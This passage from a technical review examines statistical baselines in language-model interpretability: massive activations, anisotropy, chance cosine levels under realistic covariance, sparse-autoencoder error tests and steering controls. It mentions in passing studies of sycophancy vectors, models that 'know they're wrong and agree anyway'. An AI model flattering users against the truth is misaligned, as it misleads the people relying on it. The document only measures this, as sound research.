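To test this, Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with an added function that weakens the gradient through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank, but the attention sinks remained. A control that changed only the gradients, not the forward computation, gave the same result. This is strong evidence that training pressure contributes to the extreme values, at least in the Llama-like models they trained.

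Changes to the architecture or the training data can also separate the two phenomena. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are across heads.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
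| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squashing each coordinate separately instead of normalising | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, set by the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The changes in the second and third rows remove most of the spike but leave the sinks. The gate removes most of both the spike and the sinks, presumably because a head that can switch itself off no longer has to direct unused attention to a sink. In the last row, sinks become rarer while the largest activation grows tenfold.

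Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, concluded the opposite, that models need these outliers. Vemula gave small models a second, protected stream that alone produced the output, and the outlier appeared there too. However, the model may have copied it from the ordinary stream, because the map that carried content between the two was initialized as the identity and the outlier sat on the same coordinate in both. The outlier was also modest, typically seven times the size of the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in the standard model.

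Suppressing outliers during training is safer than deleting them afterwards. Vemula describes earlier work in which zeroing just the few largest values made a trained model collapse. Removing sinks doesn't necessarily remove rogue dimensions. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS, whose attention has built-in learned sinks, still has fixed coordinates that are large across tokens.

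### Do the dominant directions carry information?

A model can depend on a direction that carries no information about its input. Shi and colleagues found that once the massive activation has formed in Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for prompts from different tasks. It works like a constant that the model may need but that can't be used to tell one text from another.

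The evidence is mixed on whether the directions that ordinary tokens share are only a nuisance. Older work on word vectors, reviewed in the syntactic-smoothing paper, assumed that the largest components encode frequency instead of meaning and removed them. Several studies reported better results on word and sentence comparisons after reducing anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues' probes identified a text's language only when they used the directions outside the top two components, which suggests that dominant directions can hide information.

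But frequency and syntax are information too. For example, a direction for formal language will probably overlap with frequency, because formal words tend to be rarer. The same review lists studies in which reducing anisotropy did not reliably help language understanding, and in which higher anisotropy may have helped to cluster texts by meaning. Bernas and colleagues cite a more basic objection, that isotropy can conflict with having clusters at all. Suppose two equally common classes of text have centres at −3 and 3 on one axis, with variance 1 in every direction within each class. The total variance is 10 on that axis and 1 on every other. The dominant direction is the one that separates the classes, so deleting it would make them indistinguishable.

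Bernas and colleagues also found that training acts strongly along directions in which activations are organised. At checkpoints during training, they fitted a small set of directions to the activations and measured how much of the gradient's squared length lay along them. These directions captured more of it than control sets with the same number of dimensions, in both BERT-style and GPT-style models. This is evidence that the directions aren't just noise, but a component shared by all tokens could also receive large gradients, so the result doesn't show that they encode meaning.

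*S2D* takes the middle position that the dominant directions carry meaning but their extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of the optimiser. The evidence it cites, from optimisers and rotated training, supports only the claim about magnitudes. Shi and colleagues' remedy fits this position. They masked some of the coordinates that RMSNorm amplifies most before the attention step, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved slightly on the knowledge test MMLU, from 53.8% to 54.3%. They advise weakening sinks rather than eliminating them.

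Removal is therefore easiest to justify for tokens with massive activations, which carry little information about the text and can dominate the covariance used to draw a matched null. It is harder to justify for the high-variance directions of ordinary tokens, because the concept being tested may lie along them. If those directions stay in both the data and the null, a concept vector won't look significant merely because it points where activations vary most. However, a concept that does lie along a dominant direction becomes harder to distinguish from chance.

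## What does chance look like in an anisotropic space?

The isotropic value of 1/√d assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations have a measurable mean μ and covariance Σ, and the chance values computed from them are often ten or more times larger. Most of these values depend on the participation ratio rather than the model's width.

The table uses a model with 4,096 dimensions and a participation ratio of 40. The trace, tr Σ, is the total variance, equal to the sum of the eigenvalues. "Typical" means root-mean-square, which equals the standard deviation when the average is zero. A data-drawn direction is the direction of a random vector with covariance Σ.

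| Quantity | Isotropic null | Value given the data's shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of two activations | 0 | ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ) | 0.70 if the spread is 0.65 times the mean's length |
| Typical cosine after centering | 1/√d | 1/√PR | 0.16 instead of 0.016 |
| Share of squared length inside a k-dimensional subspace | k/d | k/PR | 7.5% instead of 0.07% for k = 3 |
| Share of variance along one direction | 1/d | 1/PR | 2.5% instead of 0.024% |
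| Cosine of two differences from one baseline | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

All of the values in the third column are approximations, and each has conditions.

### Two activations with a common mean

Let x and y be two independent activations. Each is the mean plus its own deviation. The deviations are unrelated, so the dot product x·y averages ‖μ‖². The squared length of each activation averages ‖μ‖² + tr Σ. If lengths don't vary much, the expected cosine is the ratio of the two, which is the formula used earlier:

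E[cos(x, y)] ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

Suppose that in some layer of width 4,096 the spread, √(tr Σ), is 0.65 times the mean's length. The expected cosine between two raw activations is then 1/(1 + 0.65²), or 0.70. A cosine of 0.3 would be well below average, even though it is 19 standard deviations above zero under the isotropic null.

Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, derived this average and an approximate variance:

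Var[cos(x, y)] ≈ (tr(Σ²) + 2μᵀΣμ) / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)²

The variance formula treats every activation's length as fixed, which overstates the variance when the mean is large. An activation that extends further along the mean has larger dot products with the others, but it is also longer, so dividing by its length cancels part of the increase. For the earlier cloud with 1,000 coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.027 around the average cosine of 0.5, compared with 0.021 when the lengths are allowed to vary.

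Subtracting the common mean from every activation removes this effect, and Adler and colleagues do this before computing any of their metrics. The covariance still matters, both for centred activations and for difference-of-means vectors, where the common mean cancels.

### After subtracting the mean

Centred activations have an average dot product of zero, so the size of chance cosines depends on the average squared dot product. Hold x fixed and average (x·y)² over y. The result is xᵀΣx. Averaging this over x gives tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The squared length of each vector averages tr Σ, so

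E[cos²(x, y)] ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1/PR

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* writes the participation ratio in the same terms, as the square of the average squared length, divided by the average squared dot product of independent points. A low participation ratio therefore means unrelated vectors usually have large cosines, positive or negative.

When all eigenvalues are equal, PR is d and the formula gives 1/√d. Smith and colleagues show that, within their approximation, equal eigenvalues minimise the variance of cosine for centred data. So the isotropic null is the narrowest possible for a given d, and any unevenness in variance across directions makes chance cosines larger in magnitude.

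The same formula covers difference-of-means vectors. Suppose we split texts at random into two groups of n and subtract one group's mean activation from the other's. The resulting vector has covariance 2Σ/n. Rescaling a covariance doesn't change its participation ratio, so two such vectors from separate texts also have a typical cosine of 1/√PR. Using more texts makes these meaningless vectors shorter but doesn't spread their directions more evenly.

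### What is a cosine of 0.3 worth?

With a participation ratio of 40, the typical chance cosine is 0.158. A cosine of 0.3 is then 1.9 standard deviations from zero, rather than the 19 an isotropic null would give, and about 6% of unrelated pairs would lie beyond ±0.3. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that two directions share a concept, especially if a researcher has looked at many pairs.

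A participation ratio of 40 is realistic. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured participation ratios on 240 texts per model. Some measurements came from the content of the user's request, and others from a control token just before the model's reply, where the study reads the decision to refuse. The last two columns give 1/√PR for those measurements.

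| Model and position | PR | Typical chance cosine | 0.3, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, last content token | 97.3 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, last content token | 42.4 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, mean over content | 40.4 | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mean over content | 26.7 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B, control token | 14.7 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, control token | 10.2 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
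| Qwen2.5-7B, control token | 8.6 | 0.34 | 0.9 |

Small samples make the participation ratio too low, because 1/PR in a sample of n activations is roughly the true 1/PR plus 1/n. With 240 texts, a measured 97 suggests a true value near 160, and a measured 40 suggests about 49. The chance cosines in the upper rows are therefore somewhat too high, but correcting them would hardly change the bottom rows. Averaging squared cosines over pairs of different texts avoids this bias.

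Permutation tests give chance cosines of similar size. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared a difference-of-means vector for sycophancy with one for false statements in six models, and used 500 permutations per model to estimate chance. The 95th percentile of the chance cosines was 0.30 in Qwen3-8B, 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 in Gemma-2-2B. A cosine of 0.3 would have been within the chance range in five of the six models and borderline in Qwen3-8B. The real cosines, from 0.437 to 0.728, all exceeded the 95th percentile for their model. But Llama's 0.437, which is 28 standard deviations from zero under an isotropic null, exceeded it by only 0.06.

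Using the isotropic formula as a significance threshold can therefore produce many false positives. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses a threshold of three isotropic standard deviations for text embeddings because more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within it, which is correct for isotropic vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, this threshold would be a cosine of 0.047, and about 77% of unrelated pairs would exceed it if the participation ratio were 40.

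The correction is sometimes smaller. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* treats a cosine of −0.1 or lower between the outputs of adjacent layers as a sign that the later layer is partly cancelling the earlier one's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, that cutoff is about six standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null. Under a null built from the layers' real outputs, a typical case of this cancellation is about three standard deviations from zero, which is weaker but still notable. Both nulls assume that adjacent layers are independent, but each layer's input includes the previous layer's output, so the study relies on interventions for its causal claim.

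One more condition matters when a researcher compares many directions with the same reference direction u. The typical cosine of a data-drawn direction with u is

√(uᵀΣu / tr Σ)

when u has length 1. This is the square root of the share of variance along u. It averages out to roughly 1/√PR only if u is itself data-drawn. If u is the axis of greatest variance and accounts for 20% of the total, the typical chance cosine is 0.45.

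This affects the Amazon-review check by Scherbakov and colleagues, who used the average of their concept vectors as the reference direction. That average probably lies along a direction of high variance, so the chance value could be larger than 1/√PR. Their cosine of about 0.3 isn't evidence of a link with good versus bad until someone measures the share of variance along the average vector. If the concept vectors have similar lengths, their participation ratio of 10.3 also implies a typical cosine of about 0.31 between any two of them. Some of that overlap may be real, since the concepts are related, but a cosine of 0.3 doesn't distinguish one pair from the others.

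### Captured variance and subspaces

The variance of activations along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. For an isotropic u, this averages tr Σ/d. For a data-drawn u, it averages about tr(Σ²)/tr Σ, which equals tr Σ/PR. A data-drawn direction therefore captures about d/PR times as much variance as an isotropic one:

4,096 / 40 ≈ 102

A concept direction that captures 50 times the variance of an isotropic direction captures only half as much as the direction of an arbitrary centred activation, so the factor of 50 alone doesn't show that the concept direction is important. The choice of baseline also matters in experiments that delete a direction to see how the model's behaviour changes. Deleting an isotropic direction removes 0.024% of the variance on average, compared with 2.5% for a direction drawn from the data, so an isotropic control may leave behaviour unchanged because it removes so little variance.

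Researchers often measure how much of a vector lies inside a subspace, such as the span of several concept directions. Any k-dimensional subspace contains on average k/d of an isotropic vector's squared length. For a data-drawn vector, the expected share is the fraction of the total variance inside the subspace. If k data-drawn directions span the subspace, each adds about 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio, so the expected share is about k/PR. With k = 3 and PR = 40, that is 7.5% of the squared length, or 27% of the length.

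This approximation requires k to be much smaller than PR. As k grows, each new direction overlaps more with those already in the subspace and adds less. With k = 50 and a participation ratio of 40, the formula gives 125%, which is impossible. On average, any k directions can capture at most a share equal to the sum of the k largest eigenvalues divided by tr Σ. *On Projections to Linear Subspaces* (2022) notes that averaging over every possible set of k data points is infeasible, so in practice people sample random sets or approximate the average from the covariance.

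For the formula to work, the subspace must also follow the directions in which activations vary. Reblitz-Richardson applied it to a three-dimensional subspace of moral concepts at OLMo's control token, where it gives a typical projection of √(3/14.7), or 0.45 of a vector's length. The measured 95th percentile for data-drawn directions was 0.557, which is about the right size, since an upper percentile should exceed a typical value. At the corresponding position in Llama, the formula would give 0.54, but the reported null was 0.148, probably because the moral directions there lie outside the main directions of variation.

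### Differences that share a baseline

Researchers often build several vectors by subtracting the same neutral baseline from different sets of activations. These vectors can have high cosine similarity with one another even when the sets don't meaningfully differ.

Let a, b and c be three independent activations from the same distribution. The differences a − c and b − c both contain c's deviation from the mean, with the same sign. Their dot product averages tr Σ and the squared length of each averages 2 tr Σ, so the expected cosine is about 1/2. Geometrically, three random points in a high-dimensional cloud are nearly equidistant, so they form an almost equilateral triangle with angles of about 60 degrees.

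This result holds in isotropic spaces too. It depends on the shared baseline, not on the shape of the cloud, although the cosines vary more around 1/2 when the participation ratio is low. With averages of n activations for each condition and m for the baseline, the expected cosine is

(1/m) / (1/n + 1/m) = n / (n + m)

A baseline nine times larger than each condition lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.1, and an independent baseline for each condition lowers it to zero. Experiments that measure several perturbations from one shared activation can have the same problem.

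A larger baseline doesn't help if the baseline differs systematically from all the conditions, for example because its texts are shorter. Every difference vector then contains the same real offset, and the cosines between them can approach 1. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes this problem in single-cell biology, where researchers subtract the average gene activity of control cells from that of each treated group. When the controls differ from all treated groups in the same way, the average effect of all treatments correlates strongly with the effect of each one. A model that predicts this average for every treatment can then score well without learning anything about the individual treatments.

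### When one coordinate dominates

The formula 1/√PR is approximate because it divides by the average squared length, whereas a cosine divides by the lengths of the two vectors being compared. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the squared length is √(2/PR) times its average. With a participation ratio of 40, that is about 22% of the average, which is small enough for the approximation to work. Smith and colleagues likewise require that no single eigenvalue dominate. In their simulations of centred data with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, the predicted and simulated variances had a correlation of 0.9995.

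Rogue dimensions violate this condition. Reblitz-Richardson found a coordinate in Qwen2.5-7B that held 59% of the variance. If the other 41% is spread evenly over thousands of coordinates, the formula predicts a typical cosine of 0.59.

To calculate the value exactly, scale the total variance to 1. The large coordinate is √0.59 times a standard normal number g, and the squares of all the other coordinates add up to almost exactly 0.41. The large coordinate's share of the squared length is

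w = 0.59g² / (0.59g² + 0.41)

The other coordinates contribute almost nothing to the dot product of two activations, so the squared cosine is the product of their values of w. Because these values are independent, the typical cosine equals the average of w, which is 0.40 after integrating over g. The formula gives too high a value because the activations with the largest dot products are also the longest.

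The distribution in this example is also far from a bell curve, and about half of all random pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.3. The conclusion about a cosine of 0.3 at a participation ratio of 40 is less sensitive to this error. If one coordinate had 16% of the variance and the rest were spread evenly over the others to give that ratio, the exact typical cosine would be 0.13 instead of 0.16, and 0.3 would be 2.3 standard deviations from zero.

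Extreme values on a few tokens cause a much larger error. In the earlier example, one token in 1,000 had an extreme value and the participation ratio was about 1.1, so the formula gives a typical cosine near 0.96. The actual typical cosine is below 0.03 because few pairs include an extreme token.

Simulation is therefore safer. A researcher can draw several thousand pairs of centred activations from different texts, keeping the same token positions as in the experiment, and compute the percentiles of their cosines. This requires no assumptions about eigenvalues or normality. Even approximations designed for normalised Gaussian vectors need such checks, and *Projected Normal Distribution* (2025) compares its formulas with a million samples for each distribution tested. Quigley points out that a null can match the data's participation ratio and still differ in the rest of the spectrum, so knowing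 that ratio alone isn't enough.

### Real separation can look like chance

The isotropic null makes ordinary overlap look meaningful, and it can also hide unusually low overlap. Suppose activations spread evenly over 40 of 4,096 dimensions, and a concept vector has 0.25% of its squared length inside a ten-dimensional subspace built from other concepts. Under the isotropic null, the expected share is 10/4,096, or 0.24%, so the result looks like chance. But a vector drawn from the data would average 25%, and a share as low as 0.25% would occur about once in a billion draws. The concept therefore appears to be separate from the others, a pattern that neuroscientists have also found in motor cortex.

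A single low cosine is much weaker evidence of separation. At OLMo's control token, Reblitz-Richardson found an absolute cosine of 0.10 between a direction for refusing and one for moral judgment. Under an isotropic null, this is a significant overlap, more than six standard deviations from zero. It is well below 0.41, the 95th percentile of the data-drawn null, and Reblitz-Richardson interprets it as active separation. But with a participation ratio of 14.7, roughly 30% of unrelated pairs would have a cosine that close to zero. The result rules out a strong overlap but doesn't show that the model separates the two directions more than chance would.

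Sampling noise can also produce a low cosine. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cosine between two independent estimates of the same difference-of-means vector. If n examples per class are split into two halves, the class means are δ apart, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, then

E[cos] ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nδ² / (dσ²)

With 200 examples per class, 4,096 dimensions and class means 10σ apart, κ is 4.9 and the expected cosine between the estimates from the two halves is only 0.55, even though both estimate the same direction. For anisotropic noise, the total variance within a class replaces dσ². A researcher who finds a low cosine between two concept vectors should therefore first check how well each vector agrees with a second estimate of the same concept.

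## Has the isotropic baseline changed published findings?

The isotropic baseline has changed several published findings, and the best-documented case concerns sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that their errors disturb GPT-2's predictions far more than random changes of the same size, and called the errors "pathological". Later that year, other researchers repeated the comparison with directions matched to the data, and much of the gap disappeared.

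### The errors that looked pathological

To rebuild an activation x, a sparse autoencoder gives each dictionary vector dᵢ a weight fᵢ(x), which is zero for nearly all of them, and adds the weighted vectors to a constant b:

SAE(x) = b + f₁(x)d₁ + … + f_m(x)d_m

Training minimises the squared distance between x and SAE(x), plus a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. The autoencoders in Gurnee's main experiment had 24,576 dictionary vectors, 32 times the number of coordinates in GPT-2 small's activations (768).

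This objective rewards closeness, but a close reconstruction can still change what the model does. Gurnee therefore replaced x with SAE(x), ran the rest of the model and compared its next-token predictions with the originals. The measure was the KL divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered model gives them 75% and 25%, it is 0.14.

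Gurnee also replaced x with a point in an isotropically random direction, at the same distance from x as the reconstruction. Over about 2 million tokens, the reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point, depending on the layer. The reconstruction's length didn't explain the gap, since giving the original activation that length without changing its direction had almost no effect. Nor were errors at different tokens merely adding up, since replacing a single token's activation instead of every token's still left more than a twofold gap at that token. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

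Gurnee listed anisotropy among the possible explanations. Suppose activations occupy 500 of 1,000 dimensions, and changes in the other 500 have little effect on the model. About half of an isotropic change's squared length then lies in those other 500 dimensions.

A formula that Luo and colleagues use for steering shows how large this effect could be. For a small change of length c along a unit vector v,

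KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. On average, vᵀFv is tr F/d for an isotropic direction and about tr(FΣ)/tr Σ for one drawn from the data. The second value is larger if the model is more sensitive in the directions where activations vary more. If the model is equally sensitive in k dimensions, ignores the others, and has all its activations within those k, the ratio is d/k.

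That gives a factor of 2 in Gurnee's example. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a factor of 2.2 would require k to be about 350, and a factor of 4.5 would require about 170. GPT-2's variance is more concentrated than that, since Rudman and colleagues' scores imply a participation ratio below about 139 in every layer. Anisotropy could therefore explain the whole gap if the model's sensitivity follows the variance, which only an experiment could show.

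### Random directions matched to the data

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had already compared isotropic and data-matched directions in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*. They moved the last token's activation at an early layer of GPT-2 small and measured how far it could go before the predictions changed. Moving it in isotropic directions had much less effect than moving it towards random points drawn from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. They concluded that isotropic directions are "not a good baseline" and used data-matched ones for the rest of their experiments.

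Heimersheim and Mendel mainly asked whether the model treats real features differently from noise. When they moved a real activation, the model's predictions barely changed at first, and in one experiment this plateau lasted until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. The plateau ended sooner when they moved the activation towards another text's activation than when they moved it towards a matched random point. They read this as possible evidence of error correction, in which the model suppresses small amounts of noise spread over many features but responds when the same change falls on a few real ones.

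### Five kinds of direction at one layer

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested both results with a wider set of baselines. They changed GPT-2 small's layer 6 activations at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The changes ranged in length from 0 to 101, compared with an average distance of 81.6 between two real activations.

| Direction | Construction | Subtracts the original activation? | Average effect on predictions |
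|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Gaussian vector with identity covariance | No | Smallest |
| Covariance-matched mixture | One matched random draw minus another | No | Clearly larger than isotropic |
| Real mixture | One other text's activation minus another's | No | About the same as the matched mixture |
| Covariance-matched difference | A matched random draw minus the original | Yes | Larger than either mixture |
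| Real difference | Another text's activation minus the original | Yes | Largest |

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's substitution test. Reconstructions again changed the predictions much more than isotropic points at the same distance, but the effects of both mixtures were much closer to those of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the covariance-matched mixture produced nearly the same average KL divergence as the reconstructions from several autoencoders, including the one Gurnee had used.

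The match was less consistent at other layers. Lee's forum write-up (2024) reports that the reconstruction did more damage than the matched mixture at some layers and less at others. Neither version explains the variation, which could come from the autoencoders, the baseline or the layers themselves. The comparison also uses averages, and the pattern was less clear in the individual curves that Lee and Heimersheim examined.

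The new baseline weakened a second finding. Earlier in 2024, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had reported that single dictionary vectors change the output more than isotropic directions do, which suggested that autoencoders find directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the larger effect for every autoencoder they tested. But some dictionary vectors had more effect than the covariance-matched mixture and others had less. The vectors with the largest effects came from autoencoders that use fewer features at a time. Lee notes that these vectors may just lie closer to the directions of greatest variance.

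### The cost of subtracting the original

The table also shows a flaw unrelated to isotropy. Directions computed by subtracting the original activation from another activation have larger effects than those computed without this subtraction, whether the other activation is real or random.

The reason may be geometric. Each activation is the mean plus a deviation. Moving from the original activation toward an unrelated one adds the other's deviation and subtracts the original's, and the subtraction accounts for about half of the direction's squared length. If the two activations are 81.6 apart, a step of length 20 removes about a quarter of what distinguishes the original token from the average. A step of the same length along a mixture direction does not specifically remove the original's deviation.

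Lee and Heimersheim identified this flaw in the earlier experiment on error correction, which had used only difference directions. Real directions had seemed more disruptive than matched random ones, but the gap nearly vanished when the original activation was not subtracted from either. In a note added to the earlier post, Heimersheim wrote that confidence in the sensitive-direction result had fallen and that baseline effects might largely explain it, but did not withdraw the finding that isotropic directions are a poor baseline.

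Subtraction can't fully explain the earlier result, because both kinds of difference direction remove the original to about the same extent. Perhaps real content has more effect when it replaces a token's own content than when it is added to it. Lee and Heimersheim's experiments don't test this.

### Does matching the null make the errors harmless?

The new baseline changed how unusual the errors look, but not how much substituting SAE(x) changes GPT-2's predictions. At layer 6, the reconstruction error does about as much harm as an equally long step along the difference between two unrelated activations. A good reconstruction should do less harm than that, because it should lose mainly what the model doesn't need.

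The errors differ from random noise in other ways. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) still cites the original result as showing that the errors are pathological, but its own findings don't depend on a choice of random direction. It reports that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable from the activation, and that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. So the error carries systematic information about the input that a mixture of unrelated activations lacks, and a null that ignores the original activation may still be imperfect for these errors.

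A low KL divergence wouldn't prove faithfulness either. Some autoencoders are trained end to end, with an objective that directly penalises changes in the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim found that steps along these autoencoders' errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose sharply. In the forum write-up, Lee suspects that these autoencoders keep predictions stable by using parts of the space that real activations rarely occupy. If so, they would pass the substitution test without having found the model's own features.

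### Newer models and contrastive directions

Experiments in 2026 tested again whether models respond more strongly to real features than to random directions, using Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The candidate features were difference-of-means vectors for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female, each built from thirty matched prompts per side. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, so the comparison never used an isotropic null.

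The researchers rotated each activation at an early layer and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. In all three models, the contrastive vectors produced a response at much smaller angles than the random directions. Dictionary vectors from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like the random directions. The result held when they measured KL divergence instead, and when they added the vectors without keeping the activation's length fixed.

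This is better evidence than the original GPT-2 experiment, but a version of the subtraction problem may remain. The English-to-Mandarin vector contains the negative of the average English activation, so applying it to English prompts, as the researchers did, removes something those prompts share. A difference between two unrelated web texts wouldn't do that. Starting from prompts in a third language would help separate the effect of adding Mandarin from that of removing English.

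### When a random direction changes behaviour

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found that a random direction they used as a steering control was not neutral, although steering experiments often treat such directions as neutral. They trained a probe on OLMo-3.1-32B to predict whether the next event in a story would be "social", meaning that it would change a relationship between characters. They then steered the model along the probe's direction as it wrote new stories, and measured the share of social events. Their control was a single Gaussian direction, made perpendicular to the probe's and scaled to the same length.

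The table gives differences in percentage points, averaged over 100 stories per condition. Strength is in multiples of the activations' standard deviation along the probe direction.

| Strength | Random direction vs no steering | Positive steering vs no steering | Positive steering vs random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.75 | +5.85 (p = 0.055) | +8.60 (p = 0.002) |
| 8 | −3.05 | +3.60 (p = 0.153) | +6.65 (p = 0.006) |
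| 16 | −6.58 | +17.13 (p < 0.001) | +23.70 (p < 0.001) |
| 32 | −7.81 | +26.07 (p < 0.001) | +33.88 (p < 0.001) |

At the highest strength, the random direction lowered the share of social events from 41% to 33%. None of the stories steered with it degenerated or lacked events, so a collapse in writing quality doesn't explain the drop. The probe direction still raised and lowered the share by much more.

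When steering along a random direction has its own effect, using it as a control can exaggerate or understate the effect being tested. At strength 8, positive steering is significant only against the random direction, and nearly half of that 6.65-point difference comes from the decrease the random direction itself causes. The same control understates the effect of negative steering, which caused a full drop of 32.70 points at strength 32 but only 24.88 relative to the random direction. Reporting results both with and without the random-direction comparison makes this bias visible.

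The small p-values also show only that the difference from this one random direction is unlikely to come from the particular stories sampled. Measuring how unusual the probe direction is among directions in general would require many random draws.

### Steering results under other controls

In *CogBias* (2026), a control with 100 random directions undermined the claim of a specific effect. The learned directions reduced cognitive bias scores, but isotropic directions of equal length did too, and none of the eight comparisons found a significant difference. In the comparison with the largest gap, the learned direction lowered the score by 0.116 and the random ones lowered it by 0.087 on average (p = 0.187). With 50 test samples per type of bias, this doesn't rule out a modest advantage for the learned directions. Still, isotropic directions are usually the easiest baseline to beat in steering,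 so failing to beat them is a serious problem for a claim that the learned direction is specific to bias.

A larger study, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), reached the opposite result. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj fixed each layer and strength before testing, which left 109 distinct interventions. These raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Raj then compared each intervention with three sets of 20 control directions: isotropic directions of equal length, vectors rebuilt after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, and random directions scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the intervention did.

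All three controls had average effects near zero. That alone is weak evidence that individual directions had little effect, because each control is equally likely to draw a direction or its opposite, and the two tend to have opposite effects. The average could be zero even if individual directions often changed behaviour strongly.

The spread of the control effects is more informative. The real vector's effect exceeded the control's 97.5th percentile in 105 of the 109 interventions with isotropic directions, 92 with directions matched on disturbance, and 79 with shuffled labels. Most of the effects held up under the stricter controls, but the isotropic control made the evidence look more uniform than it was. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share that passed fell from 91% with isotropic directions to 53% with shuffled labels. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive, since 20 draws can't locate a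 97.5th percentile precisely, and didn't test directions drawn from the activations' covariance. A stricter control can also reverse a result. In Luo and colleagues' audit, the sycophancy vector beat all 320 isotropic directions but failed against a sign-randomised null.

### Similarity between whole models

The same problem affects claims about entire activation spaces. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Much of the evidence is that similarity scores between models rise with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) argues that the raw scores are misleading because their chance level depends on the models' width. Choosing the best match among many layers also inflates the scores of deeper models.

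The flawed baseline here was an assumed chance level that stayed the same for every model, not a set of isotropic directions. Gröger and colleagues replaced it with a permutation null, which breaks the pairing between the two models' activations and recomputes the score. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend largely disappeared for three measures that compare the overall geometry of two spaces, but remained for measures of whether two models give the same inputs the same nearest neighbours. The calibrated evidence therefore supports the claim that models converge on which inputs they place close together, but gives little support for convergence in the overall shape of their activation spaces.

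## How are random directions drawn from the data's covariance?

To draw a covariance-matched direction, a researcher estimates the covariance of real activations and generates Gaussian noise with the same covariance. The resulting directions tend to align with those in which activations vary a lot. Neuroscientists were using this procedure on recordings of neurons by 2016.

Kimmel and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, explain the reason with two neurons that tend to fire together. Suppose the two have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. Only 11% of evenly spread random directions fall within 10 degrees of the axis on which both neurons rise and fall together, compared with 42% of directions drawn from the covariance. The isotropic null therefore makes a real direction near that axis look much rarer than it is, and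 the resulting p-value is too small.

### The procedure

```
X ← activations at the chosen layer and token positions   (n rows, d columns)
m ← mean of the rows of X
C ← (X − m)ᵀ(X − m) / (n − 1)
L ← Cholesky factor of C + 10⁻⁶ · (trace(C)/d) · I

for b = 1 to B:
    e ← d independent standard normal numbers
    z ← L e                  (add m only when testing raw activations)
    v ← z / ‖z‖
    t[b] ← statistic(v)

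p ← (1 + number of t[b] ≥ observed statistic) / (B + 1)
```

The Cholesky factor L is a triangular matrix for which LLᵀ equals the covariance. Since the entries of e are independent with variance 1, Le has covariance LLᵀ. Quigley adds a tiny multiple of the identity to the covariance so that the factorisation works when some eigenvalues are zero. Kimmel and colleagues instead multiply the entries of e by the square roots of the eigenvalues and then multiply the result by the matrix of eigenvectors, which gives draws with the same distribution.

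A shortcut for wide models avoids factorising the covariance matrix C. Multiplying each of the n centred activations by its own independent standard normal weight, summing the results and dividing by √(n − 1) gives a vector with covariance exactly C.

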